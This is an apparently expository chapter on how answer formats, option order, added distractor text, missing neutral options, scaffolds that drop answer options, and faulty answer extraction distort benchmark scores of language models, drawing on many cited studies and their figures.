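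Oddly, Luna readily affirms when it answers with letters but hardly favours the word "yes". A pull towards the word "no" might cancel its tendency to affirm in the yes-or-no format, or that tendency might arise only when the model has to translate its verdict into a code. Results with some other labels are evidence against cancellation, because Luna showed no pull towards the negative words when the labels were the Chinese words for yes and no, or "I do" and "I do not".

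A similar split appears in newer models. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight models in six languages on up to 105 short stories about right and wrong. When answering plain yes-or-no questions, every model leaned towards "no" in every language. The average was −0.11, or −0.22 on the scale used above, because the paper's formula halves the difference. But when the same models chose between two lettered statements, they leaned towards the one that repeated the question's term, such as "wrong".

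Verdict attachment also depends on how the tester reverses the question. Cheung and colleagues rewrote the whole question, so that one version asked about acting and the other about the opposite course. Huang repeated the experiment on three configurations with questions of this kind. Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with an interval that includes zero, while its pull towards the word "no" grew from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's bias changed little, from −0.91 to −0.96, but Claude Haiku 4.5's grew from −0.74 to −0.94. The +0.42 therefore describes how Luna answers "approve" and "oppose" questions, not a general habit of agreeing.

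### Why a bias near zero can mislead

A yes-no bias shows up mostly when the model is undecided, as do the flips caused by reordering options. A model can therefore seem unbiased just because the test contains no questions on which it is undecided.

To allow for this, Huang needed a measure of each model's view that didn't use yes or no. The models rated how acceptable each course was, on scales from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100, in 24 differently worded prompts. The rating of the greater-good course minus the rating of the alternative, rescaled to run from −1 to +1, gives the graded stance *θ*. A two-parameter formula then links *θ* to the answers:

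*p*₊ = σ((*θ* + *m*)/*s*) and *p*₋ = σ((*θ* − *m*)/*s*)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The *susceptibility*, *m*, is how far the format shifts the model's effective stance. The *decisiveness*, *s*, is the width of the zone in which the model gives mixed answers, so a smaller *s* means a more decisive model. The table shows an invented model with *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2.

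| Graded stance *θ* | Endorses when "yes" endorses | Endorses when "no" endorses | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (undecided) | 73% | 27% | 0.46 |
| 0.4 | 95% | 73% | 0.22 |
| 0.8 (clear view) | 99% | 95% | 0.04 |

The model's susceptibility is the same in every row, but its bias is about eleven times as large on undecided questions as on clear ones.

Three configurations had a bias near zero for different reasons. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, so a format effect could easily have shown up, but its fitted susceptibility to the answer word was only −0.03. This is the best case for real robustness, although the interval of −0.12 to +0.09 allows for a modest effect. Even this model had a verdict attachment of +0.22 when it answered with letters.

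Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas. The fit suggests sizeable pulls towards "no" and towards the first option, which were hidden by its firm views on the other dilemmas. Huang calls this saturation. Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive (*s* = 0.03) that its answers reveal little about its susceptibility.

Huang also used the formula, fitted to the original dilemmas, to predict Claude Haiku 4.5's average biases on ten new dilemmas before decoding its yes-or-no answers. He predicted −0.44 for the word term and got −0.49; for the position term, he predicted −0.37 and got −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position term better. The formula helps to explain why a bias is small, but it isn't reliable enough to correct individual answers.

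### What reasoning changed

The table compares models with reasoning off (before each arrow) and at the highest reasoning setting that Huang tested for them (after it).

| | Bias with "yes" first | Word | Position | Verdict attachment (letters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 → −0.22 | −0.70 → −0.15 | −0.21 → −0.07 | +0.04 → −0.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 → −0.04 | −0.23 → −0.06 | −0.09 → +0.02 | +0.05 → −0.02 |
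| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.27 → −0.18 | −0.15 → −0.16 | −0.13 → −0.02 | −0.01 → −0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 → −0.09 | −0.03 → −0.02 | −0.05 → −0.08 | +0.42 → +0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 → +0.11 | +0.01 → +0.10 | +0.01 → +0.01 | +0.22 → +0.12 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the largest biases, those of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6 it removed most of the position pull but left the pull towards "no" in place. Luna's verdict attachment halved while its simple bias barely changed, so a tester who only reversed the questions would have missed the improvement. GPT-5.4 mini became slightly more inclined to answer "yes".

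Asking for reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. At the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls and Sonnet 5 on 99.1%. When Huang gave Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens, it typically used seven of them.

Timing complicates some of these comparisons, because Huang collected Sonnet 4.6's answers at the maximum setting about two weeks after the others. Between June and August, an order effect in that model roughly halved even though the model name didn't change, while its yes-no bias stayed at −0.27.

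### Eighteen familiar dilemmas

The results are less certain than the 1.35 million calls suggest, because repeating the same dilemmas shows precisely how a model responds to them but little about how it would respond to others. Huang therefore calculated the intervals by resampling the dilemmas, of which there are at most 18 for any contrast. His own simulation suggests that the nominal 95% intervals contain the true value only about 90% of the time. Components as large as −0.70 or +0.42 are well beyond this uncertainty, but an interval that only just excludes zero is weak evidence.

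Nineteen of the 20 dilemmas come word for word from an earlier study, so the models may have been trained on them. Huang is the sole author and did the only human check of the free-text results described below. The multilingual experiment has more stories and two more authors, but it isn't fully independent.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

If the answer code causes the problem, a tester can drop it. Huang asked the models to state in their own words the one course of action they would take. A separate judge model classified each reply as choosing the greater good, keeping to the rule, or making no clear commitment. Without the last category, the judge would have to count a hedged answer as a decision.

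The models rarely hedged. Of 23,035 replies from 21 configurations, 97.5% contained a decision that judges from two model families both recognised. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. They never recorded opposite decisions, and all 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed itself. In a blind check of 120 hard cases, Huang's readings also differed from the judges' mainly on that point.

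High agreement between judges shows that they can read the replies consistently, but the replies still may not reflect a stable view. To check this, Huang compared the decisions with the graded ratings and with the stance from balanced yes-or-no questions. The median correlation across dilemmas was 0.87 in both comparisons, so all three methods put the dilemmas in a similar order. But a correlation ignores constant shifts, so a model could still look more willing to break rules under one method than under another.

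Huang and colleagues found similar agreement across six languages, with a median correlation of 0.92 between judgments from free sentences and judgments from lettered statements. They also noted that "yes" is an especially poor guide to the verdict when the question is phrased negatively. In reply to "Do you not agree with what X did?", "yes" can mean that the model agrees or that it doesn't, depending partly on the language.

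The researchers interpreted the same replies in two ways. A fixed rule used only the opening "yes" or "no", and a judge model used the whole sentence. The two interpretations conflicted in about 3% of replies to plain questions and 31% of replies to negative questions. Other judges re-examined a sample of the conflicts over negative questions and agreed with the whole-sentence interpretation at least 93% of the time.

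Free-text answers give less consistent results when scoring them takes more interpretation. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared open models' value profiles from ratings, forced choices and free-text answers. Across 17 configurations, the median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and forced choices but 0.43 between ratings and free-text answers.

Some of that gap may come from the scoring. Chetvergov and colleagues used programs to infer the importance of ten broad values, such as security and achievement, from each free answer. Two of the scoring methods picked the same leading value as another method for only about one in three answers. Huang's judges had an easier task because they only had to record the one decision each reply was supposed to state.

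## What happens when the wording or the set of options changes?

When a tester only reorders the options, the question stays the same, so any systematic change in the answer comes from the layout. Changes to the wording or the set of options are harder to interpret, because a new phrase, an extra detail or a missing option may change the question's meaning. A different answer may then be reasonable.

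### An irrelevant story before the question

Experiments in psychology suggest that people are more helpful near a pleasant smell and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, looked for a similar effect in language models. They put a short story or picture that should have no bearing on the answer in front of a moral question.

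The researchers took 30 stories and 30 pictures from collections that people had rated for pleasantness. A third of each were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant. In one unpleasant story, a foul-smelling drunk grabs your sleeve outside a train station. In a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties. They put the word "Later" between each story and the question.

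The clearest results come from 687 short scenarios in which one of two actions is plainly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run instead of ignoring them. The model answered A or B, and the researchers averaged its probabilities over both orders of the options, so a consistent preference for one letter would largely cancel out. The table shows the average probability of the right action.

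| | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.0% | 75.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.3% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

Unpleasant stories lowered Llama's figure by 30 points and neutral stories lowered it by 21, so most of the drop came from including any story, and only about nine points came from its unpleasantness. If the researchers had compared unpleasant stories only with no story, they might have attributed the whole drop to emotion. The other three models' figures fell by one to three points, and the drops for Gemma and GPT-4.1 were not statistically significant.

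GPT-4.1 was steady in the first test but much less stable in a second, where it had to judge other people. The models read 500 everyday situations and called each one good, acceptable or wrong. GPT-4.1's average probability of answering "wrong" was 55% with no story, 61% after a neutral story and 87% after an unpleasant one. Gemma's rose from 51% to almost 100% after an unpleasant story. However, the tests also differed in where the story appeared. It was part of the question in the first test, but in the second it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message.

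Averages can hide the effect. Shaw and colleagues also used 680 dilemmas in which both actions break a moral rule. GPT-4.1's average probability of choosing the first action was 68% with no story and stayed between 66% and 70% with one. But on a typical dilemma, neutral stories moved the probability by 10.2 points and unpleasant ones by 11.4, up in some cases and down in others, so most of the movement had little to do with mood. Any extra text seems to easily shift the model's choice in close calls, just as reordering the options easily flips it.

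The stories still shifted the verdicts on 250 longer posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The shift was up to 28 points on average, but its direction differed between models. Telling a model to ignore morally irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made the effect larger for Gemma and Llama. Pictures had similar but weaker effects.

Three of the four models in the story experiments have only three or four billion parameters, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, is well behind the models of late 2026. The experiments show that irrelevant text can change moral answers, but they are a poor guide to how much it changes them in current systems.

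### When does a reworded question still ask the same thing?

Qwen's written reasoning suggests how a story can affect the answer. After a story about a messy roommate, Qwen wrote that the user might be in a bad mood and that this could influence the decision. The story and the question, "Which of the following would you do?", both referred to "you", so Qwen may have taken the question as a request to predict what an irritated person would do.

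If so, its bad answer would be a misreading, or even a fair reading of an ambiguous prompt, rather than evidence of an unethical preference. Asking what the person *should* do would remove some of the ambiguity.

The stories may also matter morally in ways the researchers did not intend. For example, if a drunk has just grabbed someone, that person has some reason to be wary of the next stranger. Shaw and colleagues accept that moral irrelevance is subjective and that they can't guarantee it for every purpose.

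Other rewordings raise the same doubt to different degrees. Shaw and colleagues cite Oh and Demberg's *Robustness of Large Language Models in Moral Judgements* (2025) as one of several audits in which results changed with the order, wording, labels or point of view of the answers. Changing a label cannot change the moral question, but changing the point of view can, because many people hold themselves to a different standard from the one they apply to strangers.

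In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. One version of a question about the importance of religion used 1 for "very important" and 4 for "not at all important", and another reversed the numbers. Reversing the scale, or asking for the text of the answer instead of its number, often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. These changes don't alter the meaning of the question, so the shifts are artefacts.

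Their second example is less clear. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The models, told to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, then rated which version they preferred. The ratings shifted significantly between roles on three of six cultural dimensions. The researchers call the change of role trivial, but only the hiring manager's prompt mentioned "an organization focused on improvement and progress". The largest shift was on long-term versus short-term orientation, where that phrase could reasonably make a difference.

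Before running a reworded question on a model, testers can check whether its meaning has changed by having people answer it without seeing the original and comparing their answers with the scoring key. For moral questions this is not enough, since an irrelevant story may sway people too. Testers should also ask them whether the added detail gives anyone a reason to act differently. During the test, adding a neutral passage of the same length shows how much of the shift comes from extra text alone, as it did with Llama. Testers can also ask the model in a separate prompt what it has to decide and for whom, which would help reveal a misreading like the one Qwen may have made.

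### When "no preference" is missing

Changing the answer options can change a question as much as rewording it. For example, a dispute over how GPT-4o values human lives depends on one missing option.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave models forced choices between two outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people in one country or a certain number in another. They used the answers to calculate exchange rates between lives. They reported that GPT-4o values lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan, and they attributed this to deep-seated biases in the model.

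Khan and colleagues suspected that the lack of a neutral answer had contributed to this result. They asked GPT-4o to compare saving one person from country A with saving one person from country B, for every pair of the 11 countries in the original analysis. Each pair appeared in both orders, and the researchers ran every comparison three times. GPT-4o answered on one of two scales:

- The five-point scale ran from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B", with "no preference" in the middle.
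- The four-point scale was the same without the middle option.

On the five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison, so every country scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the four-point scale, some countries ranked above others, broadly as in the original study. Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking is due in large part to how the question was asked and is weak evidence of a stable preference in the model.

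Each pair appeared in both orders, so a simple pull towards Option A should cancel out, and the uneven scores in the four-point result must have something to do with the countries. GPT-4o may regard the lives as equal and, when it has to choose, fall back on some weak association with a country's name. Or it may favour certain countries but answer "no preference" because its developers trained it to do so on sensitive subjects. People can likewise tell a pollster that they have no preference and then act on one. The unanimous neutral answers fit both explanations.

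Comparing unequal numbers of lives could help to show whether the model is only breaking ties or has a real exchange rate. If it is only breaking ties, its preference for one country should disappear as soon as one option saves more people. A model with a real exchange rate of two to one would save ten people from the favoured country over fifteen from the other. Mazeika and colleagues varied the numbers of lives, but Khan and colleagues always compared one life with one life. They also averaged ratings instead of fitting curves to the choices as Mazeika and colleagues did, a difference they acknowledge. Their experiment therefore shows that GPT-4o declines to rank equal numbers of lives when it can, but not that the exchange rates are artefacts.

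If a model is undecided more often in one cause category than in another, a test that compares the categories can show a false difference even when the order of the options is balanced. A neutral option would let the tester count undecided items separately.

### When the neutral option attracts too many answers

Adding a neutral option carries the opposite risk, which Gringras observed with BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. Each BBQ item describes people in a situation and asks a question about them, with "unknown" as one of the options. In ambiguous items, "unknown" is correct, and naming a person may reveal a stereotype. In the other items, the passage contains the answer, so "unknown" is wrong.

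Gringras ran 300 BBQ items through a chain of four calls to the same model and changed only the instructions in the chain. With the mildest instructions, accuracy stayed within four points of the starting level for all six models. With instructions to review the answer aggressively for bias, accuracy fell in every model, from 96.3% to 94.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 88.7% to 66.7% for Mistral Large 2.

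Most of the lost accuracy was on the items where the passage contained the answer, and there the share of "unknown" answers rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. This suggests that the models had become too reluctant to commit to an answer, which is a different fault from stereotyping and needs a different remedy. A forum post about the study from February 2026, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, presented the lost accuracy as evidence that reviewing for bias makes bias worse, but the accuracy score alone does not show which fault caused the loss.

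The effect of such an instruction also depends on the test. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, an aggressive instruction to check for misconceptions raised the accuracy of all six models, by 0.4 to 18.7 points. Reconsidering a tempting answer helps on TruthfulQA, but on BBQ a model loses points if it abandons an answer the passage supports.

### Clues in the options themselves

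Options can also contain clues that have nothing to do with the question. If the right answer is usually the longest, or the only one with a careful qualification, a model can score well by picking the option that looks different. Gringras cites *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak and colleagues, 2025), which showed that models can often answer questions from popular benchmarks without seeing the question.

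To test whether the options contain clues to the answer, the tester removes the question, shows the model only the options, and scores its choices against the usual key. If the options contain no clues, accuracy should be close to chance, which is 25% with four options and 50% with two.

Reordering the options does not reveal whether a model is relying on a clue in their text, because the clue moves with the option. A model that always picks the longest option chooses the same content in every rotation. Its flip rate is zero, which can be mistaken for a firm view.

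Clues to the acceptable option, like a bias towards one answer letter, can create a false difference between causes if they are more common in one category. Suppose a model picks the bad option 20% of the time in every category when it judges by content, but a clue reveals the acceptable option in 40% of the "values" items. If the model always follows the clue, its bad-answer rate on "values" falls to 0.60 × 20%, or 12%, and its values look better than its knowledge.

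Moral items complicate the options-only test. In the shop assistant example, a model that sees only "keep quiet" and "return the money" can guess fairly well which one the test scores as ethical. It can do so from the ethical content of the options, which is a different kind of clue from their length. But the model can still pass without reading the scene, so a bad answer to such an item is unlikely to come from misreading the scene. To measure misreading, a tester needs items in which the scene determines which option is right.

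Models may also choose by comparing the options with each other. Gringras cites another study, by Wang and colleagues, in which models seemed to pick the least incorrect option instead of recognising the correct one. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with "none of the above", accuracy fell by up to 70.9%. A model that only looks for the best listed answer would fail this way, but so would a model that knows the answer and tends to avoid "none of the above", so the drop alone doesn't measure missing knowledge.

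### A scaffold that lost the options

The options can also disappear without the tester noticing. This happened in Gringras's main experiment, which was originally about scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that runs a model through several steps, for example to let it use tools or split up a task. Companies often deploy models inside scaffolds but test them without one, and Gringras wanted to know whether the safety scores still held inside a scaffold.

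The experiment covered six models and four benchmarks: BBQ, TruthfulQA, a set of questions that push the model to agree with the user, and a test of whether it refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. After exclusions, 60,112 answers remained for analysis.

| | Safe answers, all benchmarks | Difference from direct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 75.9% | |
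| Model reasons in steps and can use simple tools | 75.1% | −0.8 |
| Second copy of the model criticises the answer | 75.0% | −0.8 |
| Model splits the task and delegates the parts | 68.6% | −7.3 |

The first two scaffolds made little difference overall. The third, map-reduce, seemed to cause one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Accuracy fell most on TruthfulQA, from 83.5% to 64.2%. On ambiguous BBQ items, DeepSeek V3.2 made biased choices 28.9% of the time, up from 2.7% when asked directly. From these results alone, a reader could conclude that splitting up a task weakens a model's safety training.

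In map-reduce, the model first breaks the question into smaller ones. Separate calls to the same model, called workers, each answer one of these without receiving the original question. The model then receives the original question and the workers' answers, and chooses an option.

Gringras recorded the calls in 450 runs with three of the models to see what each step received. Half of the 150 map-reduce runs began with a prompt that contained recognisable answer options. The last step still received the options, but the workers almost never did. Markers such as "(A)" appeared in none of the 150 prompts for the first worker, 3 of the 148 for the second and 5 of the 125 for the third. The workers were therefore answering open-ended questions, and the model then had to match their answers to the listed options.

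Gringras next added the options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them, and reran 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ items. The comparison excludes Gemini 3 Pro because too many of its answers were unreadable. The share of the loss recovered is the gain from restoring the options divided by the original loss. For Claude Opus 4.6, this share is (186 − 157) / (189 − 157), or 91%.

| Safe answers out of 200 | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Loss recovered |
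|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Together, the five models recovered 103 of the 173 lost answers, or about 60%. The figures for individual models are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%.

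Two other comparisons support the view that lost information caused much of the drop in scores. When the models reasoned at length with the options visible, their scores changed by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30 points on the same items, so longer reasoning did not cause the drop. In a small trial with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ items, a ready-made map-reduce program that showed the workers the original question lowered accuracy by 4 points, compared with 28 points for Gringras's version.

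The February post concluded that the scaffold finding "was actually a format finding". The October 2026 version of the paper is rightly more careful. Restoring the options also changed the workers' instructions, and the repair covered only two of the four benchmarks, so it is unknown how much of the overall 7.3-point loss came from the missing options. Llama 4 lost 7.5 points on the repaired items, and restoring the options recovered none of that loss, so something else must have lowered its score. The loss is also real for anyone who uses this scaffold to answer multiple-choice questions. The repair does undermine the explanation that the models' values had become worse.

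A similar accident happened when Gringras tried three ready-made scaffolds on BBQ. BBQ stores the answer options separately from the questions, and the program that loaded the items left the options out. Because "unknown" was not there to choose, four models never chose it, which looked like a large increase in bias. Gringras discovered the error only by reading the exact text the models had received.

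### What else the scaffold rewrote

Map-reduce also rewords the question, because the model writes the workers' questions. This may explain some odd results on the test of deference to the user. Map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but the share of cases in which the model resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4.

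Each item in this test includes a description of the user, often with their politics or values. Gringras checked whether these details appeared in the workers' questions. Opus resisted the user's view in 18.7% of cases when they did and 46.0% when they did not. The scaffold may have made Opus more deferential by repeating the user's views in the workers' questions, and made Llama less deferential by often leaving them out.

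This is only a possible explanation. The model selects which details to carry over into the workers' questions, and it may include the user's views more often on items where it would have deferred anyway. To test the explanation, a tester would have to write the workers' questions in advance, with and without the user's views.

### The same items with and without options

After discovering the lost options, Gringras tested how scores change when the options are removed on purpose. Five models answered 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The table also includes exam questions from MMLU and some factual questions about AI as two controls that don't measure safety.

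| | Items | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting the user's opinion | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The models looked safer but less knowledgeable when they were given no options to choose from. The format affected deference much more in some models than in others. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 42.1% of its multiple-choice answers and 75.0% of its open-ended ones, while GPT-5.2 went only from 57.1% to 60.0%. GPT-5.2 was therefore the least deferential of the five models on multiple-choice questions, while Opus was the least deferential on open-ended ones.

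Gringras suggests that a model may be more likely to agree with the user when agreement is a listed option than when it has to produce the agreement itself in an open-ended answer. The lack of a middle position could also contribute, because many of these items ask for an opinion, and a model that would give a balanced answer in its own words has to take a side when given only two options.

The main objection is that Gringras also scored the formats differently. A program compared the multiple-choice letters with a key, while a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the open-ended answers. If its grading was lenient, the models would look safer in open-ended form even if they behaved the same.

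The February post answered this objection with the two controls. It argued that a lenient judge should also have raised the scores on MMLU and the facts about AI, and it did not. But the judge followed separate instructions for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient about deference and strict about exam answers. The factual control is also very weak, with only ten items and a 95% interval from −16 to +15 points. The October paper accepts that the controls can't rule out a lenient judge.

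Other checks were reassuring but limited. A second model reviewed 30 of the open-ended BBQ answers and found none that the judge had scored too generously. GPT-5.2 rescored 200 answers, and its scores matched the originals on 90% of the 198 it could use, but those answers came from the main experiment, not from this comparison. Gringras notes that having people score the answers without knowing their source would be a stronger check.

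Part of the MMLU gap arose because three of the 50 questions referred to the answer options and made no sense without them. Excluding these three reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points among the answers to direct questions. In some of the other open-ended answers that the judge marked wrong, the model had noticed that the question was incomplete and asked for the missing information, which was scored as a lack of knowledge.

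The BBQ gap fell from 16.2 points in the February post to 4.8 in the October version. The open-ended score is 99.2% in both, so the whole change comes from the multiple-choice score, which rose from 83.0% to 94.3%. If both versions cover the same 600 answers, about 68 of them went from wrong to right. The results for the other four sets of questions did not change.

The October paper doesn't explain the revision. A different way of extracting the answer letters could have caused it, and Gringras found an extraction bug in another part of the study, but that is speculation. About 11 of the 16 points that the post attributed to the format have disappeared from the half of the comparison that a program scored against a fixed key.

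## How can answer extraction turn a right answer into a wrong one?

Before a tester can score a model's reply, a program has to find the answer in it. If the program misreads the reply, a model that reasoned correctly and stated the right answer still fails the item. A researcher may then look for the cause of a mistake the model didn't make.

### One reply, four recorded answers

Suppose a tester asks for the least common multiple of 4 and 10 and offers the options A. 14, B. 20, C. 40 and D. 80. The model replies, "A common mistake is to multiply the numbers, which gives (C) 40. The right answer is twenty." The model has chosen B, but the usual readouts can record four different things:

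- A first-token readout ignores the written reply and records the likeliest first letter. This reply starts with the word "A", so the program will probably record option A.
- A text pattern searches the reply for something that looks like an answer, such as a letter in brackets. It finds "(C)" and records C.
- A program that matches the reply to the option texts might search the last sentence for "14", "20", "40" or "80". The model wrote "twenty", so the program finds none of them and records no answer.
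- A judge model receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and decides whether the reply is right. It will probably recognise that "twenty" means 20.

Better programs would avoid some of these errors. For example, a program that matches by meaning instead of by characters should treat "twenty" and 20 as the same answer. But a pattern that suits one model's way of writing may fail on another's.

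Even a perfect extractor can record the wrong option, because the model may choose the right option but give the wrong letter. Nowak and colleagues give the example of a science question on which Gemma 3 12B gave a letter that contradicted its reasoning. When they replaced the letters with dashes and had the model write out its chosen option, its answer agreed with its reasoning.

### First tokens and written answers

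Reading the answer from the first token made sense for early language models, which often didn't follow instructions well enough to write a usable answer. Chat models do write answers, but they may begin with "Sure!" or "Answer:", and the most likely letter at the first token may not be the one they go on to choose.

In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) told four chat models of the time to answer MMLU questions with a single letter. They then measured the mismatch between each model's most likely first letter and the answer in its written reply.

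| | The two readouts disagree | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Gemma was the weakest of the four models when they were scored by first-token probabilities, but the second best when scored by written answers. Gemma usually wrote "Answer:" before the letter, but reading the probabilities at the letter instead of the first token made the results only slightly more stable.

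The written answers also varied less than the first-token answers when the researchers added typos, swapped words or reordered the options. They measured this variation by entropy, which is zero if a model always gives the same answer. When the options were reordered, Gemma's entropy was 0.87 for first-token answers and 0.56 for written answers. For Mistral, whose first-token and written answers rarely disagreed, it was 0.52 for both.

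*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a newer test of 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. Average accuracy on MMLU was 39.9% when each model's answer was the candidate it gave the highest probability. It was 59.4% when the models wrote only a final answer, and 62.0% when they could reason first. The models had no room to reason in either of the first two conditions, so reasoning can't explain the gap of nearly 20 points between them.

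Asking for a bare answer makes the reply easier to parse but can make the model perform worse. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, average accuracy was 73.6% with reasoning and 43.1% without. A tester who imposes the bare format on every category will therefore lower some categories' scores much more than others.

### Failure rates from zero to over 90%

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues asked the models to end each reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, which they then extracted with a text pattern. The table shows how often the pattern found nothing. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH contains harder mathematics problems with no answer options.

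| Replies with no readable answer (%) | ARC-Easy | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.0 | 1.6 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 2.6 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 98.7 | 94.1 | 83.0 | 6.3 | 54.1 |

A model's failure rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its failure rate on another. Llama 3 70B never failed on ARC-Easy but failed on 92% of MATH, while the small EuroLLM model failed on nearly all of ARC-Easy but only 6% of GSM8K. Larger models usually failed less often, but Llama 3 70B failed far more often on MATH than the 8B version.

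The researchers capped replies at 2,048 tokens, so some failures may be replies that were cut off before reaching an answer. That doesn't explain most of Llama 3 70B's failures on MATH, because a judge model found enough correct answers among the unparsed replies to raise Llama's accuracy by 71.5 percentage points. By contrast, on a 30-question mathematics exam from 2024, the pattern failed on ten questions for Gemma 3 27B, and the judge found a correct answer in only one of those replies.

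The pattern can also match a reply and still cause a right answer to be marked wrong. On MMLU, it failed to parse only 0.1% of Qwen3 32B's replies, yet the model's measured accuracy was 27.9 points below the judge's figure. The program required an exact match with the correct letter, so extra words after the letter may explain the gap. For Qwen3 4B, the gap was only 3.1 points. Scoring both models by text pattern would therefore have reduced the larger model's lead by almost 25 points, and the parse-failure rates would not have revealed the problem.

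These figures depend on the judge, which seems reliable for this task. Its verdicts matched people's on 97.5% of 3,212 labels. But judges vary widely. On MMLU replies, Qwen3 14B matched the reference verdicts 98.6% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the text pattern and 50.2% for Qwen3 0.6B. Replacing a text pattern with a poor judge can therefore make the scores less accurate.

### A false language gap

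Like letter bias, extraction failures create a false difference when they affect one group more than another. A category of questions that calls for long calculations will lose more answers to token limits than one that calls for a single sentence. If the tester compares languages, differences in how they write numbers can have the same effect.

Peter, Vilar and colleagues tested 11 models on 250 arithmetic problems in English and ten other languages (*Mind the Gap... or Not?*, 2025). GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, which looks like a failure to transfer its mathematical ability to French.

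The extractor, from a widely used public test script, took the last number after a word such as "Answer". It deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point. French can use a comma for decimals and a full stop for thousands, so the extractor turned "12,00" (twelve) into 1200 and "2.000" (two thousand) into 2. It also didn't convert Bengali numerals into the digits used in the answer key.

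The researchers wrote a new extractor and corrected faulty questions. For example, one German translation was missing the word "not", which reversed the question's meaning.

| Accuracy (%) | Original | New extractor only | New extractor and corrected questions | English, after both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, French | 88.4 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
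| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 81.2 | 99.6 |

The new extractor alone raised Gemma's Bengali score by 41 points without any change to the model's replies. GPT-OSS 20B still trailed by 18 points in Swahili after both changes, so it may really be weaker in that language.

The gains from the corrected questions are less certain. Peter and colleagues looked for faulty translations among the questions that most strong models got wrong, and revised the faulty ones until models could solve them. Some of the revised questions may therefore have become easier as well as more accurate.

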